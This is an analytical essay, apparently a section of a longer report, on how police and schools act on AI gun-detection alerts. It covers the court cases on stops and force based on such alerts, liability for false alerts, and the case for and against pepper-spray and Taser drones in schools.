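| Witnesses | Nobody at the school has reported seeing a gun directly. |
| Time | The picture is from 7:04. |
| Status | School safety staff cancelled the alert at 7:06. |

A dispatcher who had to fill in the last line would have found no reason to send anyone. While an alert is still open, the dispatcher can radio a short version: "Unconfirmed camera alert, possible gun, no witness."

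Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording changes what officers do, and the failure of "appeared to be" in Taylor's experiment is discouraging. But "appeared" is common in police reports. Naming the source may work better, since the West Point cadets followed an adviser's opinion less often when the researchers described the adviser as still in testing. A police academy with a simulator could test the wording by repeating Taylor's experiment with it as a fourth message.

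**Officers should approach in a way that gives them time to observe.** A dispatcher who hears of a weapon must pass it on, as Taylor acknowledged to Forensic, so some officers will always arrive believing a false report. Taylor advises officers to slow down where possible and approach from positions where they can observe the scene for themselves. At Kenwood, an officer watching from across the parking lot would have seen some boys waiting for a ride home. In Chicago, an officer farther from the boy, using the car for cover, might have had time to see the sparks.

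Because waiting would be a terrible mistake if someone inside were shooting, the rule should depend on what officers know besides the alert. They should go in at once if they have reports of shots or screaming, or a witness who has seen the weapon. If they have only the alert, they should stop at a distance, look, and call the person in charge of the alert before anyone draws a gun.

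## Deciding whether an alert gives legal grounds for force

Officers need almost no legal justification to stop at a distance and look. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but driving to a public place, watching someone and asking a question is neither a search nor a seizure. Officers need reasonable suspicion to stop a person, probable cause to arrest them, and a serious threat to someone's safety before they shoot. An alert that justifies one of these steps may fall far short of justifying the next.

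### Stopping and searching

An officer has reasonable suspicion when they can state specific facts suggesting that a particular person is involved in a crime. The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which also lets officers pat down a stopped person's outer clothing if they have reason to think the person is armed and dangerous. The US Supreme Court has never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, though it said in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) that the likelihood can be considerably below 51%.

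The closest Supreme Court case to a gun alert is *Florida v. J.L.* (Ginsburg, 2000). An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Two officers found three young men there, one of them in plaid, doing nothing unusual. They frisked all three and took a gun from the pocket of J.L., who was 15. The justices unanimously held the search unlawful. Finding the gun did not make the search lawful, because courts judge a search by what the officers knew beforehand.

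Florida argued that the tip had proved accurate because the boy, the shirt and the bus stop all matched. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that this showed only whom the caller meant, and that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" to justify a stop. Officers can make the same mistake with camera alerts. If they find a boy whose jacket and location match the picture, they have confirmed that he is the boy in it, but they have learned nothing about what was in his hand.

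Officers responding to a report about one person know even less about his friends than about him. The officers in Miami frisked two young men whom nobody had accused of anything, and police at Kenwood allegedly handcuffed four boys over an object in one boy's hand. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four, wants officers trained to look for separate grounds for each person they stop.

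An alert differs from an anonymous call in some ways that help the police. The Court feared that anyone could have an enemy searched by phoning in a lie, but software doesn't generate alerts out of malice. Officers can also look at the picture, and if it plainly shows a rifle, they are in much the same position as if they had seen the rifle through a window.

But a detector also has a track record. In a concurring opinion in *J.L.*, Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that Florida had offered no data on how reliable such tips were, and suggested that police might have grounds to believe a caller who had been right two nights in a row. By that reasoning, a detector's past alerts should count for or against it. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed the police, a record that would help the defense more than the prosecution.

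Even an accurate alert may not suggest a crime. J.L. was too young to carry a gun legally, but many adults can. In *Northrup v. City of Toledo* (2015), a passer-by called 911 about a man walking his dog with a pistol openly on his hip, and an officer disarmed and handcuffed the man. A federal appeals court held that the pistol alone gave no reason to suspect a crime, because Ohio allowed people to carry guns openly.

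In *J.L.*, the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for guns that would let police search someone on a bare report that he has one. A Florida appeals court, quoted in a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case, reasoned that officers who don't search the man must wait until he "brandishes or uses the gun", which it found unacceptable. But officers can also watch him or walk over to talk. The Supreme Court left open whether a report of a bomb would need less support, and whether officials may search on weaker grounds in airports and schools. Police acting on a school alert may therefore have more latitude, especially as guns are nearly always illegal there.

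### Gunshot alerts in court

Appeals courts have considered several stops based on gunshot alerts, but don't yet seem to have ruled on one based on an alert from a camera that detects guns. In *United States v. Rickmon* (Flaum, 2020), Officer Travis Ellefritz went to a short dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois, at about 4:40 a.m. after two ShotSpotter alerts and a 911 call. He stopped the only car he saw as it was leaving and found a handgun under the passenger seat. Prosecutors said the gun belonged to Terrill Rickmon, who had a bullet wound in his leg.

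Two of the three judges compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop. They upheld this stop because a caller had also confirmed the gunfire and mentioned cars leaving, there was no other traffic, and a shooting is an emergency. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, arguing that nothing distinguished the car except "that it existed." Ellefritz had admitted that he would have stopped any car on the street. Wood noted that bakers and baristas also drive at that hour, and that nobody had suggested Rickmon fired the shots.

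Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was more receptive to such alerts in *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Dougherty, 2026). Two alerts reported five shots on a Pittsburgh street at about 2 a.m. An officer who said he arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second alert saw Jamar Foster and a woman in a parked car, with nobody else in sight. Foster got out and walked towards a house while the woman seemed to be grabbing her purse and other things. The officer ordered him back. Five of the seven justices found that the alerts, the quick arrival, the empty street and what they called evasive behavior together gave the officer reasonable suspicion. They declined to treat the alerts as anonymous tips, but acknowledged that any one of these facts alone might not have been enough.

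In her dissent in *Foster* (2026), Justice Christine Donohue accepted that the gunfire was real but found too little to connect Foster with it. ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to process a sound, so the officer saw Foster at least 40 seconds after the last shots. In that time, a gunman could have left and an innocent couple could have parked. The officer also said the system was accurate to within 80 to 100 feet, a range that can include several houses in a crowded neighborhood.

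The chance that a particular person fired is the chance that the sound was gunfire, multiplied by the chance that, if it was, this person fired. If the first is 60% and the second is 25%, the chance that the person fired is 15%. A perfect microphone would raise it only to 25%, and if three people were standing there instead of one, their chances would add up to that 25%.

The shots did come from Foster's car. According to the criminal complaint, his companion said she had fired her pistol by accident. Foster was convicted of drunk driving and driving with a suspended license. His lawyer told TribLive that he went back to prison for nearly two years because the arrest violated his parole.

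Judges also disagree over whether police should need less suspicion when the suspected crime is more serious. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Nimmer*, three justices said they should, while three others gave the ShotSpotter alert no special weight, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). The first view has some logic, since a larger possible benefit can justify acting on less suspicion. But every gun alert concerns a grave danger, so this rule would reduce the suspicion required for all of them, including the false ones. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the refusal in *J.L.* to make an exception for guns.

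### Facts that never reach the officer

In *Rickmon*, the government also wanted to rely on a caller's report of "a bunch of gunfire" and five cars driving away. The judges refused to count it because the dispatcher hadn't passed it on. Evidence known only to a reviewer or a dispatcher may not help justify a stop.

In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin only if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. Under that rule, a stop based on a cancelled alert is probably unlawful, even if the officers sincerely believe the alert is still active. Baltimore County could reply that the Kenwood principal's call was a new report from a known person, but the principal had seen only the same video.

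Police sometimes face no consequences for an unlawful stop. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn five months earlier but left in its computer. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the mistake was isolated negligence. The Court suggested that it might treat reckless or systematic errors differently. A department that keeps failing to record cancellations after one bad incident will therefore find it harder to defend the next incident.

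### Pointing a gun

Pointing a gun at a person is a use of force, and *Graham v. Connor* (1989) requires any force police use in a stop or arrest to be objectively reasonable. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a shop for orange juice, seen a long line and hurried out. A watching officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham left in. Officers handcuffed and injured Graham before learning that nothing had happened in the shop. The Supreme Court told judges to consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether they are resisting or trying to escape.

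A report of a gun affects the first two of these but doesn't settle them. In *Robinson v. Solano County* (2002), police in California were answering a call about a man who had shot two dogs. He had put his shotgun away and walked out unarmed to meet them, but they pointed guns at his head. A federal appeals court held that this was excessive force, but that the officers didn't have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

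The officers in *Foster* drew their guns because the alert and Foster's walking away made them fear that he was armed. The alert both gave them a reason to suspect him and made a man walking to a house look like a gunman trying to escape. The majority had to decide only whether the officer could order Foster back, so its opinion doesn't settle whether the officers were entitled to point guns at him.

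### Shooting

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot a fleeing 15-year-old burglary suspect, although he was fairly sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and that they must give a warning where they can. A gun alert alone can rarely establish such a threat, because it doesn't show what the person intends.

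Until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Barnes v. Felix* in 2025, some courts judged a shooting only by the moment the officer fired. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, heard a radio alert about a car with unpaid tolls and pulled over its driver, Ashtian Barnes. When the car began to move off, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and, two seconds later, shot and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was plainly in danger. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges must also consider the events leading up to a shooting, since these may make later behavior look more or less threatening.

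An alert is one of the earlier events that courts must consider under *Barnes*, so the ruling can help either side. A sudden movement looks more dangerous after a report of an armed man, and less dangerous after a report that no witness has seen a gun, followed by several quiet minutes at the scene. But only facts "then known to the officer" count, so an officer whose dispatcher left out the doubts about an alert has a better defense than one who heard them.

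The Court did not decide whether it matters that an officer helped create the danger. That question is important for armed responses to alerts because officers who rush up to a suspect leave themselves little time to decide whether to use force.

### Who answers for wrong information

Human rights law applies to how the authorities planned an operation as well as to the final shot. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) allow police to kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life." Courts often cite the principles, though they are not a treaty. Under these principles and related case law, the threat must be imminent. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, described this in 2014 as a matter of seconds, not hours. Force must also be necessary, meaning nothing milder would work,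 and proportionate, so police can't kill someone to prevent a minor harm. An alert may help show that a threat is imminent, but not that talking, waiting or locking a door would fail.

In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers had been told that the three had parked a car bomb that they could set off by pressing a button. There was no bomb in the car, and none of the three was armed or carrying a detonator. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. It found that the authorities could have stopped the suspects from entering Gibraltar, had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence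 was wrong, and had passed guesses to the soldiers as certainties. The nine dissenting judges warned against judging the operation with hindsight.

The *McCann* decision fits false gun alerts well. An officer who hears "man with a gun" may act reasonably on that message and still shoot an innocent person because somebody else left out the word "possible". Under *McCann*, the state cannot defend itself by saying that the officer was sincere. Britain's domestic courts have also held the organization responsible. In 2005 police in London killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking health and safety law.

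*McCann* doesn't bind American courts, and American law makes it harder to hold the organization responsible. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the victim shows that a policy or custom of the city caused it. Officers are immune from damages unless earlier cases made it clear that what they did was unlawful, and very few earlier cases involve camera alerts.

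In their lawsuit, the Kenwood students accuse the police of an unlawful stop, school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. They also want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper rules for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026), the law professor Michele Gilman says the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between Omnilert's product and the harm, but that what school officials and police did afterwards doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's own negligence. Omnilert's best argument is probably that the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal called for help.

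Omnilert faces the opposite complaint over a gun its software missed at Antioch High School in Nashville. The company had marketed the software as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Lawsuits over missed guns encourage a company to forward every doubtful detection, but if false alerts can also lead to damages, it has a reason to be more careful.

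### Force from a device with nobody there

The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply to homeowners or private guards, but the law of assault and self-defense does. The best-known American case on armed devices is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse in Iowa, tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. It badly injured Marvin Katko's leg when he came in to steal old bottles and jars. A jury awarded him $30,000, and Iowa's Supreme Court upheld the award. Owners may not use a device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person, and the Brineys couldn't lawfully have shot a man for taking jars from an empty house.

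An owner's right to use deadly force may not extend to a device that fires on its own. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), California's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose trap gun had shot a 16-year-old in the face. The court reasoned that a person who is present may realize that deadly force isn't needed, but a device will fire anyway. A modern camera can distinguish far more than a tripwire can, perhaps including a rifle from a jar, but it can't establish whether the person is a burglar, a lost hunter or the owner's nephew. A remote operator could ask, if the machine has a loudspeaker and the person has time to answer.

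### The same alert in peace and in war

Police generally need to know what a person is about to do before using force, but under the law of armed conflict, soldiers mainly need to know who the person is. They may attack an enemy combatant who is threatening nobody at that moment, even one who is asleep or walking away, as long as he hasn't surrendered and isn't too badly wounded to fight. They may not attack civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.

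Suppose that at 3 a.m. a camera triggers an alert for a man with a rifle at a fence, and a reviewer agrees that it is a rifle. The fence surrounds either a power station in a country at peace or an army base in a war zone. The table compares whether there are legal grounds for force in each case as more facts become known.

| What the people watching learn next | Police at the power station | Soldiers at the base |
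|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Go and look, but don't shoot | Keep checking, and presume he is a civilian |
| He is an enemy soldier, asleep beside the fence | No equivalent, since a sleeping man is no imminent threat | May attack |
| He aims the rifle at a guard | May shoot if nothing milder will protect the guard | May shoot |
| He drops the rifle and raises his hands | May detain him, but not shoot | May capture him, but not shoot |

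The answers differ most in the second row. In the first, they are closer than many people would expect. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian. In places where farmers and shopkeepers keep rifles, a rifle is only weak evidence that a man is a combatant. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its military's *Law of War Manual* has included a similar presumption since 2023. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Britain, for instance, applies the protocol's rule only where "substantial doubt" remains after checking.

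A police force that borrows military rules can misread familiar words such as "proportionate". Police judge whether a shot is proportionate by weighing the harm to the suspect against the harm he threatens. Soldiers weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and they don't count the life of an enemy combatant. Police must also arrest a suspect if they can do so safely. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2009 that soldiers must sometimes capture an enemy they could otherwise lawfully kill, but several governments and military lawyers disagree.

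A soldier's wider freedom to kill depends on there being an armed conflict and on the target's part in it, so a police department gains no right to attack anyone on sight by buying an army's detector. Soldiers guarding a base in a country at peace need much the same grounds for shooting as the police.

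## Judging a proposal to arm a remotely piloted machine

The law lets police use force to protect themselves as well as other people. An officer operating a machine remotely rarely needs protecting, so supporters of armed drones and robots argue that the operator can wait until the danger is clear. Critics reply that people use force more readily when they risk nothing and only have to press a button.

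### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine others. After negotiations failed, police steered a robot up to him and set off the explosives it carried. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that no police department had killed a suspect with a robot before.

The Dallas case is a poor precedent for acting on an automated alert, where the main doubt is whether there is any threat at all. Police there knew without a detector that the man was dangerous. People have argued since about whether police had to kill him at that moment. The robot made it safer to wait, because no officer had to walk into his line of fire, but it also let police kill him without an assault in which more officers might have died.

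San Francisco considered arming police robots in November 2022, when a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and get approval for its use. The city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to allow robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and police had no alternative. The board reversed itself within about a week. EFF calls San Francisco the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but advises other cities to go further. A ban on deadly robots does not cover drones, pepper spray or Tasers.

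Axon, which makes the Taser, had already proposed a less-lethal machine. On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon (2022) announced that it was developing a remotely operated Taser drone meant to stop an attacker in under 60 seconds. Barrett (2022) reported that the company's concept video showed drones housed in school ceilings, in cases like smoke detectors. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* reports that chief executive Rick Smith, in an earlier book, had imagined a microphone launching the drone automatically when it detected gunfire, although a person would still decide when to fire.

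Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned, writing that the plan had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem." Smith paused the program and called the drone "an idea, not a product", Government Fleet reported.

Axon has not abandoned the idea. It bought a military drone maker the following year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In October 2025 its president, Josh Isner, described Taser drones that would wait on school roofs, fly themselves to an attacker and aim with targeting software, while a police department decided whether to use force. This account comes from TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025). Axon doesn't appear to have put such a drone on sale.

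Isner's version would give the operator less to do than Smith's 2022 design, in which a pilot flew the drone. A police officer who only approves a target that software has picked is in much the same position as a reviewer looking at a gun alert, and is just as prone to automation bias.

### How the school drones work

Another company has since put drones into schools, with pepper spray instead of Tasers. News reports call it either Campus Guardian Angel, the name of its system, or Mithril Defense. An emergency is meant to unfold like this:

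1. A teacher presses a panic button or uses an app. Teachers can also text or call, according to The Washington Times (2025).
2. The alarm reaches a control room in Austin, Texas. Each team has 11 people, including four pilots, a commander, someone who tracks the attacker and others who talk to staff and parents, according to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*. They look into the alarm while they activate the drones.
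3. Drones fly out of boxes in the school's hallways and larger rooms. The pilots steer by the drones' cameras and a detailed map of the building, and aim to reach the attacker within 15 seconds.
4. A siren sounds, and the pilot orders the person through a loudspeaker to drop the gun and lie down.
5. If the person doesn't surrender, the pilot uses pepper spray and then rams them at 50 or 60 miles per hour, as chief executive Justin Marston told Prieur (2025) for *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*.

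Marston compares the ramming to a blow from a baseball bat. The Washington Times reports that each drone weighs four to six pounds. A five-pound drone at 60 miles per hour carries about seven times the energy of a 90-mile-per-hour fastball, and a fastball that fast can kill someone if it hits their head. The right term for the ramming is therefore "less-lethal" rather than the company's "non-lethal."

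Pilots may also skip steps. Bill King, a co-founder and former Navy SEAL, said they would need to "escalate a lot faster" against someone shooting into classrooms, according to ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026). Escalating faster makes sense during a massacre, but it means the decision to use force may come within a second or two of the pilot first seeing the person.

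The company's most important safeguard is that only a sworn school district officer may authorize force, The Washington Times reported. It is hard to see how this works in 15 seconds, since the officer may be running towards the noise, without a screen, when the pilot asks for permission. Georgia also plans to try the drones in schools without their own police officer. A school board should ask who gives permission there, what that person can see, and what the pilot does if nobody answers. If the officer gives general permission in advance, the pilot in Austin effectively decides whether to use force.

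### What would change if a detector launched the drones

At present, people trigger the system. According to Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026), staff can send an alarm through the app or through other security systems connected to it. Volusia County, where Deltona High School is, already uses gun-detecting cameras as well. King told ClickOrlando that they supply a location and a picture of the suspect, and that if someone takes a gun out of a truck in the parking lot, "I'm getting that cue." Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cue launches a drone by itself. But with the connection in place, a change of procedure could allow it to do so without new equipment.

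That change would greatly increase the number of launches. In the invented district used earlier, cameras in a school of 1,000 students raise about ten false alerts a day, and a reviewer forwards 4% of them. If every forwarded alert launched drones, the school would have about 72 needless launches a year, or two a week.

The control room would struggle too, because its teams would have to answer false alarms as well as real attacks. King told Government Technology that four teams could protect every school in Texas, because the state had never come close to having four attacks at once. But a thousand schools like the invented one would produce 400 needless launches a day. If each launch kept a team busy for five minutes, together they would occupy nearly five teams throughout a seven-hour school day.

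A teacher's alarm isn't proof of an attack either, since the teacher may have heard only a dropped tray. But unlike software, the teacher can tell someone in Austin what they saw. A detector can also make teachers' alarms less reliable as evidence. Suppose a false alert causes a lockdown, and six frightened teachers press their buttons when they hear the announcement. The control room now has an alert and six alarms from different rooms, which looks like overwhelming confirmation, although all seven come from one misread picture.

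A cautious school could let the detector direct operators to the fixed cameras and let a person decide whether to launch a drone. Flying a drone to the scene can also provide a second look, but sending a five-pound machine speeding through a crowded hallway with its siren on is much riskier than opening another camera feed. Operators should be unable to use force until someone confirms an attack from evidence other than the alert.

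### Whether the drones would stop an attacker

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, so even a short distraction could save lives. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that Deputy Trevor Autrey, Deltona's only school police officer, expects the drones to show him where the attacker is and help him get there sooner. The company also says its drones are safer than a school officer firing live rounds. A single pepper ball is probably safer than a single bullet, but pilots might fire far more often than officers would.

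The system may cost much more than first estimated. Marguerite Roza, who studies school finance at Georgetown University, told The Washington Times that it costs about $20 per student a year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. But a company spokesperson later quoted about $8 per student a month, or $96 a year, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*. That is more than two-fifths of the cost of an officer, who also deals with fights, visitors and other problems at the school.

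Michael Dorn, a consultant who testifies as an expert in school-shooting trials, calls using drones to stop school shootings "a really impractical approach" in Blad (2026), *Drones to Stop School Shootings*. Gunmen move quickly, and when several teachers press their alert buttons, the control room may not know where to send the drones until the attacker has left. The drones also can't open doors, and a lockdown, which is still the best-tested protection, closes doors throughout a school. In the Uvalde shooting, which the system's founder says inspired it, the gunman was behind a closed classroom door. The drones can break ordinary windows, but not ones coated in ballistic film.

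Laura Carno, who trains teachers in Colorado to use firearms, said any distraction is better than nothing but that a killer "can continue to shoot through distractions." EFF adds that someone who shoots at a drone may hit the people fleeing behind it. King welcomes such shots, saying in WPTV's *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings*, "If you're shooting at the drone, we love that." Which view is right depends on where the drone is. A bullet fired at a drone near the ceiling of an empty hallway will probably hit the building, while one fired at head height may travel the length of the hallway. Pilots can position the drone safely only if they know where the students are.

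Marston hopes that the drones will one day be as common as sprinklers. But a sprinkler responds to heat and doesn't have to tell one person from another, and if it opens by mistake, it causes water damage. Marston got the idea from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian special forces told the company that their drones had been shot down once in 600 missions, which is good evidence that small drones are hard to hit. But those drones attack soldiers, and their operators seldom have to pick out one armed teenager among hundreds of others.

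### The 2026 pilots

Florida provided $557,000 to equip three high schools: Deltona, Godby in Tallahassee and Boyd H. Anderson near Fort Lauderdale. The company expected to have the systems running by the end of March 2026, but the pilot officially began on August 1, and workers were still finishing the installations as students returned. Deltona has 39 drones in 13 boxes, covering places such as the auditorium, cafeteria and gym. The company told WTXL that it hadn't tried to protect the entire school, so the 15-second goal may not apply to an attack elsewhere on the 72-acre campus.

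Georgia's legislature approved about $500,000 for five schools, which the state had not finished choosing in July. John Adams Academy, a charter school in Colorado, is paying for its own drones. Florida has approved another $564,000, and three more districts will join.

In October, Roebuck was still describing what pilots at Deltona could do, not what they had done. Nobody appears to have used the drones against a real attacker, either during the pilot programs or before them.

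The pilot programs are unlikely to show whether the drones work. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. Blad reports that the United States had 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths by late May 2026. At that pace, about 30 of the country's roughly 100,000 public schools would have such a shooting in a year, and a group of three average schools would have one about every thousand years. Even if the three pilot schools face ten times the average risk, a year without a shooting would not show that the drones work. When asked how the company would measure success, its representative Taylor Worthington mentioned feelings of safety and deterrence. But people may well feel safer even if the drones would fail in an attack, and nobody can count the attacks the drones deter.

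Florida could learn more from the false alarms. It should record every alarm, every launch and every time a pilot aimed at someone who turned out to be harmless. It can also stage attacks. The Texas Tribune reported 25 demonstrations, and Marston says that in one of them the drones overwhelmed three special-forces soldiers playing the attackers. Such tests show whether pilots can find and hit someone, but they are much weaker evidence that pilots can avoid hitting the wrong person, particularly when the target is a mannequin standing by itself, as in the online videos EFF describes.

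### What a remote operator can't see or hear

Remote operators have some advantages over an officer at the door. They can look through several cameras at once, and a colleague can keep track of the attacker while the pilot flies. But they miss much of what an officer at the scene would notice without trying.

A drone camera with a 120-degree view misses two-thirds of its surroundings, including anyone behind the drone, while a person standing in a hallway sees almost everything in front of them and can glance over a shoulder. A wide lens also makes objects appear smaller in the picture. The seven-inch pistol from the earlier example, which was 35 pixels long at 16 feet on a fixed camera, would be about 13 pixels long in a 1,280-pixel-wide picture from the 120-degree camera.

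An ordinary camera does not record depth, so a small object close to the drone can look like a larger one farther away. The pilot may also misjudge the gap between an attacker and a student behind them, which matters a great deal if the drone uses pepper spray and even more if it rams the attacker.

The drones' microphones are inches from spinning rotors and a siren, so a pilot who orders someone to drop a gun may not hear the person answer, "I'm a police officer." The operators should silence the siren before listening for a reply.

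**Knowledge of bystanders.** The map of the building shows walls and doors, but not the visiting parents in the library or the coach who has just taken the gun from the attacker. An officer who works at the school might recognize the coach, but a pilot in Austin could mistake him for the attacker.

**A steady link.** At 50 miles per hour, a drone covers 73 feet a second. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, the drone is about 15 feet ahead of where the pilot sees it. Carno doubted that anyone could fly the drones well from "many states away", but distance adds little delay, because a signal in optical fiber crosses 1,000 miles in about a hundredth of a second. Compressing the video and sending it over a busy wireless network can take much longer. Marston told Prieur that the pilots use "a secure channel on the internet", but Community Impact reported a network separate from the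 open web and the school's Wi-Fi. A buyer should find out what the link depends on, who could break into it, and whether it still works when 1,800 people use their phones at once in an emergency.

Most of these limits produce warning signs, if the operators know to look for them.

| Failure | Signs in the control room | What the operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Several alarms from different rooms start with one mistake | The alarms follow a lockdown announcement, and no caller has seen a gun | Count them as one alarm until somebody reports an attack first-hand |
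| A plain-clothes officer looks like the attacker | The person holds a gun but isn't firing, and moves towards the noise | Hold off and ask police on the radio who is inside |
| A fleeing student looks like the attacker | The person is running the same way as everyone else | Follow the crowd back to what it is running from |
| Someone presses the button by mistake | Other cameras show people walking normally, and nobody has called 911 | Call the person who pressed it, and keep the drones in their boxes |
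| The picture freezes or lags | The clock on the video stops, or the drone reacts late to the controls | Stop using force and switch to another drone or camera |
| Bystanders are out of view | A second camera shows people beside or behind the target | Don't spray or ram, and move to draw any shots away from them |

None of these signs is proof, because an attacker may also lower the gun and walk calmly towards a noise. The operators are therefore bound to target some innocent people and miss some attackers, and a school should find out how often before it allows force. It could hire actors to play the attacker, the officer, the coach and a crowd of students, vary the roles without telling the operators, and count how often the operators target the wrong person.

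### The spread of police drones

Police departments are acquiring much of what they would need to operate armed drones, although for a different purpose. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had federal waivers to launch drones ahead of officers and fly them beyond the pilot's sight, according to EFF. The government had issued more of these waivers in ten months than in the previous seven years. The drones carry cameras, and federal rules forbid adding a dangerous weapon. But the launch stations, remote pilots and video links are already in place, so arming a drone later would mostly mean attaching a weapon to it.

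Software increasingly does the flying, so one operator can manage several drones. In Lawrence (2026), *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, explains how police could expand their use of drones without hiring an operator for each one. That may be sensible for drones that only carry cameras, but if they could use force, an operator watching four screens might have to decide whether to use it within seconds of turning to the right screen. According to TBPN Digest, Axon also hopes to use data from 911 calls to launch drones before a dispatcher has decided anything.

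In 2020 Skydio promised not to put weapons on its drones. According to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, Bry said in an interview on June 15, 2026, that the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that it wasn't Skydio's place to tell customers what they could do. As EFF acknowledges, the interviewer had asked about the military, so Bry did not announce armed police drones. EFF still concludes that Skydio won't restrict any of its customers. Bry's reason, that the decision belongs to people "putting their lives on the line", could also apply to the police, but it fits remote force badly because the operator is not in danger.

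In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The deal concerns drones sent ahead of officers, but it means that Axon, which wants Taser drones in schools, will sell drones made by Skydio, which has backed away from its promise.

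A police department can quickly change its own rule on arming drones, as happened in New Orleans. The department's 2024 drone manual banned weapons of any kind, and on April 16, 2026, a police captain told the city council that no drones were armed. A version dated June 21 allowed weapons with the police superintendent's written approval. Three days later, the council voted 4–3 to pay for more drones. A local group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began calling council members, and by July 1 the ban was back.

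The department described the June version as a draft and said it would not arm its drones. However, the file's name suggested that the policy was meant to take effect on June 21, according to The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Either way, when the council voted on the drones, the department's website carried a rule that council members hadn't seen. In August the council required police to publish flight logs, but it set no enforceable limits on how they use the drones. The ban on weapons in New Orleans therefore still depends on a manual that the department wrote itself.

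### Whether distance delays force or invites it

An officer who sees a hand come out of a pocket may have half a second to decide whether they are about to die. A pilot risks losing only a drone that costs about $3,000, and nobody should spray or ram a person to save a drone, so the pilot can keep watching until the hand is empty or a gun is clearly visible. At Kenwood High School, a pilot could have kept a drone near Taki Allen until the bag of chips was obvious, and no officer would have needed to draw a gun.

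The operator could have waited equally well with an unarmed drone. Waiting helps most when nobody is under attack, which is also when an alert is most likely to be false. Weapons on the drone help only during an attack, when someone may die with every second of delay. A machine's ability to wait is therefore a good reason to send one with a camera and a loudspeaker, but the case for arming it has to rest on speed. The faster the company's pilots act, the less they benefit from being out of danger.

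Matthew Guariglia of EFF told 404 Media that force would become "so much less emotionally and physically burdensome" if officers could use it by pressing a button. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. Distance also removes the fear that surely causes some mistaken shootings. A pilot in Austin with a commander listening and a recording running might wait longer to fire than an officer alone in a dark parking lot.

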